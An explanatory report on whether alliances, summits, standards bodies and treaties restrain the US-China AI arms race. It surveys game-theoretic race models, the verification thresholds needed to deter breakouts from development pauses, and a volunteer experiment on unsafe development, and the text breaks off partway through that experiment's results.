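# Do international alliances and standards bodies restrain the AI arms race?

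## What an AI arms race is and how coordination could slow it

An AI arms race is a competition in which states, and the companies they depend on, speed up the development or military use of AI because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. Governments and companies also coordinate on AI through many channels, which include technical standards committees, international summits, government institutes that test AI models, United Nations forums, talks between Washington and Beijing, and alliances of friendly states. Here, "coordination body" means any such standing forum, organisation, network or channel. Some of these bodies exist to make AI safer and others to help their members win the race. It is an open question whether they slow the competition, speed it up or have no effect on it.

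### Racing and the security dilemma

Political scientists usually define "arms race" more narrowly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which covers only comparable rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. Military AI fell far short of this standard. One estimate put US military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition", a contest between armed forces to learn to use the technology.

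A spending test works better for battleships than for AI. Private companies do most of the investing in AI, as Scharre acknowledges, and they would spend much of that money for profit even without a rival state. Coordination is concerned with the behaviour that a rival causes, so racing here means going faster, or taking less care, than one would if the rival were not doing the same. A company that drops a month of safety testing to launch before a competitor is racing, but one that launches in March because customers want the model then is not. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes role-playing exercises in which races started between companies, between state-backed companies and directly between states, so a body made up only of governments may miss some races.

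States can enter an arms race even if none of them wants to dominate. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard explanation, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at British shores.

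AI probably makes this worse, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count ships. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that measures of AI capability are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. A cautious government will then assume its rival is ahead. Speed adds to the pressure. Scharre argues that if one army automates its decisions to react faster, its rival has to automate too, and both end up with less control over their own forces.

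It is not certain that the United States and China are racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that the contest has no finish line and that leads don't last. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first one had shown that the method worked.

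Both groups also warn that talk of a race can bring one about. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, describes a race for "global dominance". A Chinese official who reads that has a reason to speed up AI development, which then seems to confirm that the plan was right. If the race depends partly on each side believing it is in one, a coordination body could slow it by changing that belief.

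### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theorists simplify the problem to two states that each choose to hold back or race. The two tables here show how each state ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with state A's number first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race alone.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
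| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

State A does better by racing, whatever State B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although joint restraint would have given them 3 each. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each side gains by breaking the promise. The states need an enforced penalty heavy enough to make racing alone worse than joint restraint. Repeating the game can partly replace that penalty. If the game goes on indefinitely, as Jervis notes, racing is no longer the only rational choice, because a state that cheats today can expect the other to stop cooperating tomorrow.

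The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can run off to catch a rabbit. He then eats, and the others lose the stag.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by matching B's choice to race or hold back. Neither state wants to cheat, but either may race because it doubts that the other will hold back. They need assurance, meaning good grounds for believing that the rival is holding back.

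How much assurance A needs that B will hold back depends on the payoffs. If the numbers are treated as amounts and *p* is the probability A assigns to B holding back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should hold back once *p* exceeds one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the stag hunt to superintelligence with steeper payoffs: 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the state it leaves behind. With those payoffs, A should hold back once *p* exceeds one ninth.

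Jervis thought the fear of being cheated was the main driver of the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today takes the rabbit, even if he trusts his companions. But a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. In arms control terms, it has a long response window, the time to react to a breakout (a secret or sudden breach made to gain a lead) before the breakout becomes decisive. Anyone who believes that the first superintelligence will settle everything at once sees almost no window. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States abstains. If it counts either event as a total loss, it builds. If it were confident that the chance of China building one was below 10 percent, it would abstain.

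Researchers model the AI race as different games. Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival has reason to attack the project before it finishes, a loss of control would threaten the state that built the system, and whoever controlled it could overturn democracy at home. Winning alone would then be worse than joint restraint, which makes the race a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also rank joint restraint above winning alone in *Against racing to AGI*. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts instead with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the two powers, in which cooperation would yield the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

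The disagreement is about how much winning alone is worth, and the beliefs of the people in charge matter more here than the true level of danger. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intended. An official who believes this is playing a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt also seems a poor fit for more ordinary military AI, such as targeting software, because the winner has much less to fear from its own success.

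### Routes to restraint, and routes to a faster race

Coordination restrains a race if it makes rivals move more slowly, do more safety work or forgo a capability when they otherwise would not have. The easiest way to achieve this is for rivals to learn more about each other. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one and if both did, but did not consider that neither might build. Regular contact between officials and scientists can raise the option of mutual restraint and correct overestimates of the other side. It can also persuade leaders that winning the race would be dangerous, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without any enforcement. The risk is that contact reveals that a rival is further ahead than anyone thought.

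Common minimum rules reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. If every developer has to run the same tests before a release, none falls behind by running them. It matters which developers the rules cover because, as Rendall and colleagues warn, the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone. A rule that leaves out one capable developer may slow only the careful ones.

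Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, helps in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, it assures each side that the other is cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, penalties cannot work without it. Katzke and Futerman pair verification with conditional commitments, in which one state commits to hold back for as long as the other does. They count a public statement as a weak form of conditional commitment, because a state that breaks its word loses mainly credibility. A non-binding declaration, which states or companies sign without taking on a legal obligation, is also a weak commitment of this kind.

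States can also deny a rival the inputs it needs, chiefly through export controls, which are government rules that forbid sales of a technology abroad or require a licence for them. This is attractive because it doesn't need the rival's consent, but the rival will see it as a threat and race harder with whatever inputs it has left. Arbel and Tokson think this has already limited the value of a lead in chips. In their account, the contest shifted towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate for themselves, after OpenAI's first reasoning model revealed an algorithmic advance.

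Crisis communication has a more limited effect. Babic and Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that a breakdown in contact creates mistrust and can start a spiral in which one side overestimates the threat from the other. A hotline doesn't slow research in normal times, but it may keep an accident or a false alarm from suddenly accelerating the race.

Coordination can also speed up the race. Some alliances are meant to win it. The AI Action Plan's goal is for "the United States and its allies" to come first, and members who pool chips, energy and research can move faster than they could alone. In defense of this approach, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety when the dangerous moment came. Rendall and colleagues reply that this argument assumes the government would want to use its lead that way and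 that China would do nothing in the meantime.

Prestige also speeds up the race, though less obviously. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, describes "summit pageantry", in which governments gain standing by hosting events that produce only symbolic texts. A host that wants to look like an AI power has a reason to announce investments at the event. Countries also compete to write the rules. According to the Action Plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, which gives countries another reason to move fast. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, disagrees, pointing to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which has more influence in AI governance than in technology because it hosts talks that the larger powers want to join. If he is right, states can gain a say over the rules without racing for it.

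### The bodies, sorted by what they can do

Csernatoni sorts AI governance initiatives by the kind of text they produce, from ethical principles to binding law. A body's effect on an arms race depends more on who belongs to it and whether it can compel developers to act.

| Type of body | Members | Legal force | Power over developers | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards bodies | National standards organisations and experts, many from companies | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to the standard | Indirect | Publish agreed ways to build, test or manage a product |
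| Summits | Governments and invited companies | Non-binding | Reputation only | Produce declarations and company pledges |
| Safety institutes and their network | Government bodies | None of their own in most cases | Testing, usually with the developer's consent | Test advanced models and study their risks |
| United Nations and other intergovernmental forums | Most states, or those of a region or group | Mostly recommendations | None directly | Set shared principles and give smaller states a voice |
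| Treaties and regional law | States that join, or members of the European Union | Binding | Through regulators, where these enforce | Turn principles into duties |
| Talks between the United States and China | Two governments | Whatever the two sides sign | Potentially the greatest, since both govern leading developers | Exchange warnings and negotiate limits |
| Technology alliances | Friendly states and their suppliers | Mostly members' own laws and contracts | Through chips, funding and market access | Pool inputs and deny them to rivals |

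International agreements with broad membership tend to have weak legal force, and even binding agreements guarantee less than they seem to. The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first legally binding treaty in the field, but Csernatoni finds that it lacks a robust mechanism for reporting and enforcement.

### Outputs and outcomes

Texts, meetings and standards are outputs, which are easy to confuse with outcomes, meaning changes in what developers and armed forces do. Turobov and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that the documents converged on the same priorities, including algorithmic accountability, data protection and security cooperation. This is good evidence that the outputs agree, but it does not show whether any company or ministry acted differently, and none of the priorities the study lists concerns the pace of development.

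Judging whether a body restrains the race therefore means comparing the pace of development, safety effort and deployment with what they would have been without it. A change that follows an agreement doesn't show that the agreement caused it, because governments often sign up to what they already planned to do. Better evidence would be a difference between those who joined and similar ones who did not, or a specific decision that the people who made it attribute to the agreement.

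Several indicators are partly visible from outside, but each can mislead. Military spending on AI is hard to separate from spending on software in general. Growth in compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models) may slow only because factories are at capacity. A longer time between releases may mean caution, or only that the next model was harder to train. Military deployment is partly secret. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) warns that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that people can support any story about who is ahead by picking the right ones. The same is true of stories about who is holding back, so it helps to choose the indicator before looking at the figures.

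Time spent on testing is the closest measure of safety effort, and an example from outside AI shows how informative it can be. The V-22 Osprey is an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Scharre recounts that its developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

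## What game theory predicts about race agreements

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt reduce racing to one yes-or-no choice. In practice, developers choose how much care to take, they know only roughly how far along their rivals are, and any deal between them has to hold for months or years. Several research groups have built models with these features. Little data exists on the real race, so the models mainly show which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

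### How the number, enmity and knowledge of rivals change the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that hits every team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

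"Racing to the Precipice" models a case in which no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The paper considered this close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If *n* teams all choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ measures how much capability matters relative to safety cuts. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team also runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore raise the risk, while a larger μ lowers it because cutting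 safety then does less to improve a team's chance of winning.

The authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for some sample values:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
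| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in every row. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety because it has no other way to win. When all capabilities are public, the leader skimps on safety if the runner-up is close behind and takes more care if it isn't. When enmity is lower, as in the last row, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

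Extra teams can raise the risk, but they can also lower it if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that gambles is then less likely to win.

These formulas are exact under the model's assumptions. The most important is that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Another is that the teams can't make deals with each other. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of a dangerous equilibrium but do not model them. Their results support the more modest claim that bodies that build trust, run joint projects or merge rival teams should lower the risk, even if they impose no limits.

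### When a small lead decides the race

Research involves luck, so a team that is slightly ahead can still lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this to the model. Two states race for a dangerous military technology with the same choices and payoffs as before, but a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62 percent of the time at *m* = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the highest score is again certain to win.

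States have little reason to hurry if a little extra haste barely changes who wins. The paper proves that when states know nothing or know only their own capability, risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When states know each other's capabilities, it proves only that risk is higher at extreme decisiveness than at none.

Openness has two opposite effects in this model. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close drastically cut safety. Which effect is larger provably depends on *m*, but the value at which they balance varies with the other parameters. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and less safe when it is above 6. Nobody knows the value of *m* for AI.

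The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without backing up his claims, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper illustrates the danger of openness with Sputnik, whose public launch in 1957 led Eisenhower to prioritise a satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. Both examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and the paper says that decisiveness is difficult to quantify.

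They suggest that states expecting fast, predictable progress probably believe a race is decisive. In 2023 they treated talk of imminent human-level AI as hype and cited experts who thought it was decades away. Those forecasts now look too distant. By the authors' reasoning, AI has moved towards the range in which it is dangerous for close rivals to know each other's capabilities.

The results so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the same model, if the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and chooses less of it. With full enmity and no information, each state chooses half as much safety when the risk depends equally on both states as when it depends only on the winner, unless both would have chosen full safety in the winner-only case. An agreement that binds only the leader would not address the risk from the other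 state's tests.

A weak laggard is a problem if it gambles on a risky technology, so it may be worth offering it something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact is self-enforcing under some conditions. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the laggard is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

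### Sanctions and voluntary commitments

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which two developers race over many rounds. In each round a developer either takes precautions, which cost money and hold its speed at 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed *s*. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they split it if they tie. A careless developer that wins or ties loses everything with probability *r*, the disaster risk. Developers come from a larger population and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Experimenters have since tried the model on human players.

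If the prize is big enough to swamp the other payoffs, the outcome depends only on *s*, a careless developer's speed relative to a careful one's, and *r*, the risk that careless developers lose the prize. Two careful developers share the prize at speed 1, while two careless ones share it at speed *s* but keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. Caution is therefore better for the pair when *s*(1 − *r*) < 1, or *r* > 1 − 1/*s*. But developers copy individual success. A careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival and half of it from a careless one, whereas a careful developer gets half from a careful rival and nothing from a careless one. Careless developers thus win three half-prizes for every one that careful developers win, so caution spreads only when 3*s*(1 − *r*) < 1, or *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, caution is better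 for the pair when *r* is above 33 percent but spreads only when *r* is above 78 percent.

| Disaster risk, at *s* = 1.5 | Better for the developers together | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Precautions | Precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Precautions | Skipping them |
| Below 33% | Skipping them | Skipping them |

Only the middle region is a dilemma that calls for intervention. Jervis noted that repetition can sustain cooperation, but tit-for-tat doesn't solve this dilemma, because a developer that starts out careful and then copies its rival has already fallen behind in the race for the only prize that matters.

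Han and colleagues then allowed careful developers to punish careless ones, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them. This slows both sides down. Suppose punishment slows the careless developer by 1 unit and the punisher by 0.3. The careless developer's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins. A regulator would want that result in the middle region. But the punisher also wins when the disaster risk is below 33 percent, where both developers would have gained by moving fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. To avoid it, a regulator would have to know the risk in advance, which is hard with a new technology. Rewards that speed up careful developers don't have this side effect, but in the middle region they usually reduce carelessness less than punishment does.

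Voluntary commitments avoid the need to know the risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can pledge beforehand to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both sides make it. Anyone who pledges and then cheats faces a penalty from the other developer or from an institution such as the European Union, and anyone who declines to pledge can race freely.

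At low risk, most developers refuse to pledge and instead race, which is the better outcome for them. In the lower part of the dilemma region, the most successful strategy is to pledge, punish cheats, and race against anyone who won't pledge. Refusing to pledge then stops being profitable, because the refuser no longer meets a careful rival it can beat to the whole prize. Commitments do better than punishment alone when punishment harms the punisher little and is effective enough to cause over-regulation, or when it is too inefficient to solve the dilemma by itself. They still need a real penalty, since cheats survive when punishing them harms the punisher too much. This result therefore gives little support to non-binding declarations, which include a pledge but no penalty.

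The region boundaries were derived mathematically, assuming a very large prize. The findings on commitments come from computations with chosen values, such as a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, but the authors report similar outcomes when they vary how strongly developers imitate success. The length of the race also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) reports that in long races, some conditions call for encouraging risk-taking instead of safety compliance.

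A more serious limitation is that the model calls an outcome "beneficial" when it is best for the developers, and assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also hurt rivals and bystanders, as it does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, carelessness would be beneficial over a smaller range of risks, and the case for blanket sanctions would be stronger.

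Researchers have not settled whether penalties or rewards better support a pledge. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, found that a fixed budget achieves more coordination when an institution spends it on rewards rather than penalties. The firms in their model choose between two technologies and do best by choosing different ones, so this is weak evidence about a race.

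### How much detection deters a breakout

Penalties work only if somebody notices the breach. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the Han model by adding private regulators that catch careless companies only some of the time. In the extended model, companies that could see how hard a regulator was trying became careful only if its detection rate was high enough. If governments pay regulators only for the violations they find, a regulator that deters companies earns nothing, so it has little reason to stay good at its job. *Both Eyes Open* recommends paying regulators unless they miss a violation they should have caught.

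The necessary detection rate follows from three payoffs. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Keeping a deal is worth 4 to a state. A breakout is worth 10 if nobody detects it and −2 if somebody does. With a chance of detection *p*, cheating is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 10 − 12*p*

on average. This is less than 4 when *p* exceeds 1/2, so the state keeps the deal. If an undetected breakout pays 16, cheating is worth 16 − 18*p*, and *p* has to exceed 2/3. In general, the threshold is the gain from getting away with it (16 − 4 = 12) divided by the difference between getting away with it and getting caught (16 + 2 = 18).

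A harsher penalty can make up for weaker inspection. If a state loses 8 instead of 2 when its breakout is detected, the threshold falls from 2/3 back to 1/2. But the other side has to be willing to impose the penalty, and it has to discover the breakout within the response window. If inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *f* per month, their chance of discovering it within *w* months is 1 − exp(−*fw*). Halving the window therefore doubles the rate needed for the same chance of discovery. For a chance of 1/2, the rate must be about 0.058 per month if the window is 12 months and 0.116 if it is 6.

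### A pause with a shrinking response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this condition to a 36-month pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly continues development. If the monitoring reveals in time that one country has broken the pause, the other can restart its own programme or keep waiting.

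The payoffs combine survival, control over the technology and costs. In the main example, survival is worth 1 and full control is worth another 4, which the two countries expect to split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives each country:

- 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause
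- 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 for a breakout that the other side doesn't answer
- 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 in an open race
- 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 for waiting while the other breaks out

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If one country cheats, the other does better by restarting than by waiting (1.0 against 0.6), so the threat to restart is credible and a country that gets caught ends up in an open race. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

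Countries will also reject a pause if monitoring costs more than they gain from it. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with an open race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times the monthly rate of detection, so neither will agree to a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate, it takes 6.89 months to reach a 32 percent chance of detection. With a shorter response window, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the deal is worth.

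The window is the time the follower would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At the start of the pause it is 12 months, twice the follower's lag, because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and has less left to learn as the gap closes. The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months, so a programme that breaks out later starts from the same point with more compute.

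| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Detection rate needed (per month) | Value of the deal after paying for monitoring (open race = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries will no longer pay for enough monitoring, even though the capability gap between them hasn't changed. Other assumptions move the date:

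| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In the example, it cuts the risk under a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 percent. Cheating then becomes less tempting, and both countries can accept more monitoring. For comparison, Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, involves a five-year pause.

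Gan proves that the window for cooperation shrinks towards zero as long as the follower's research capacity keeps growing, so with fixed payoffs and monitoring costs, cooperation eventually becomes unsustainable. Because the proof depends on that growth, an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking, at least in the model. Gan also proves that open racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible, so two governments could have a workable deal available and still race.

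The dates, however, come from assumed numbers, and Gan says explicitly that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The dates are also sensitive to the example's assumptions. The main example uses milder risks than the scenario behind it, in which a full-speed race ends in catastrophe about 80 percent of the time. With the scenario's own risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a lower-risk version of the scenario, cooperation holds only until month 0.1. The example also treats the follower's overtaking of the paused leader as decisive. Yet in the same simulation, a leader that waits out all 36 months still reaches the final level of capability first, so the follower gains nothing by breaking out if finishing first is what counts.

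Inspections that deter a rational cheat may still not make a government feel safe. At the 32 percent threshold, a country that did break out would succeed 68 percent of the time, and defence ministries may want better odds. To hold the chance of success to 10 percent with a 12-month window, inspectors would need a detection rate of about 0.19 a month, more than three times what either country is willing to pay for.

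The simulations, which again use assumed inputs, estimate how much an agreement could reduce risk. A 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of global catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, the pause cuts the chance only from 99 to 79 percent. If the leading country caps its monthly risk while the follower keeps racing, the risk from the leader's own programme falls from 75 to 65 percent, but the global risk rises from 80 to 97 percent. This happens because the cap slows the leader in the last, most dangerous stretch, where the follower catches up.

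### Does it help to know more about a rival?

These models seem to contradict each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, openness is dangerous in a decisive race. But in Gan's model, agreement is impossible without monitoring.

The models differ in what rivals learn and what they can do with it, which explains most of the conflict between them. In the first two models, rivals learn how capable the other side is and can respond only by taking more or less care. In Gan's model, they know the capability gap from the start. They learn from monitoring whether the other side is keeping its promise, and can respond by restarting. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future work, but they expect information to play a different role there, because states could make their own behaviour depend on their rival's.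 A body that publishes rankings of national AI capability therefore provides a different kind of information from one that checks whether a country has stopped training new models.

It may be hard to verify compliance without also revealing capabilities, because inspectors who count chips and audit training runs will learn how far along a country is. That may do little harm while the agreement holds. But if it collapses, both sides will resume racing with a much better idea of where the other stands, and if they are close and the race is decisive, they will be tempted to drop their precautions. None of these models covers both the agreement and the race that follows its collapse. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the harm that transparency can do to a country's security. It might help if inspectors reported only breaches and kept what they learned about capabilities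 confidential.

Near-equal rivals are hard to restrain in both kinds of model. Openness makes them cut corners, and they have the least time to respond to a breakout. In Gan's example, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A clear lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it may give the follower less reason to sign. If the leader expects 60 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from the deal, and cooperation ends at month 2.9.

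## What experiments and simulation games show about racing behaviour

Game theory shows how players would behave in a race if its assumptions held. To see what players actually do, researchers have had volunteers, policy experts and AI models play simplified races and crises.

### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a version of the race that Han and colleagues had modelled. Each participant ran a company and competed with one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself, whatever the rival did:

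| Points for the round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead when the race ended won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Under the 60 percent maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds would face a 40 percent risk. Losers faced no such risk, and a setback harmed nobody but the winner.

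These rules strongly reward a little carelessness. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points, even under the 90 percent maximum. If both players always choose Unsafe, however, each can expect 61 points under the 10 percent maximum, 27 under the 60 percent maximum and only 7 under the 90 percent maximum.

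Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected players to be more careful under the 90 percent maximum than under the 60 percent one. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held among the 338 participants in the main analysis.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Share of Unsafe moves after round 1 |
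|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The two higher-risk treatments differed less in practice than they sound, because the risk depended on the player's own moves. At the average rate of Unsafe play, a winner faced a setback risk of about 34 percent in one and 51 percent in the other. This difference was still large, but it had no measurable effect.

The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Players in this treatment chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

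People responded to risk far less sharply than theory predicts. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the evolutionary model that accompanies the experiment. At its standard settings, the model predicts that players will choose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time in the three treatments. It comes closer to the human results only if players have only a weak tendency to copy success and often choose at random. This is a reason to distrust exact penalty thresholds like those in the race models, since a penalty just above the threshold may change behaviour much less than the models predict.

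### How players responded to their rivals

When the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For players who had just played Safe themselves and whose position in the race was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move (a logistic regression coefficient of 0.61). At those odds, a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time.

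The coefficient falls to 0.28 in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair of players its own general tendency to play Unsafe. A coefficient of that size means the odds rise by about a third. If there were no real association, chance would produce one at least that strong nearly 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cut-off.

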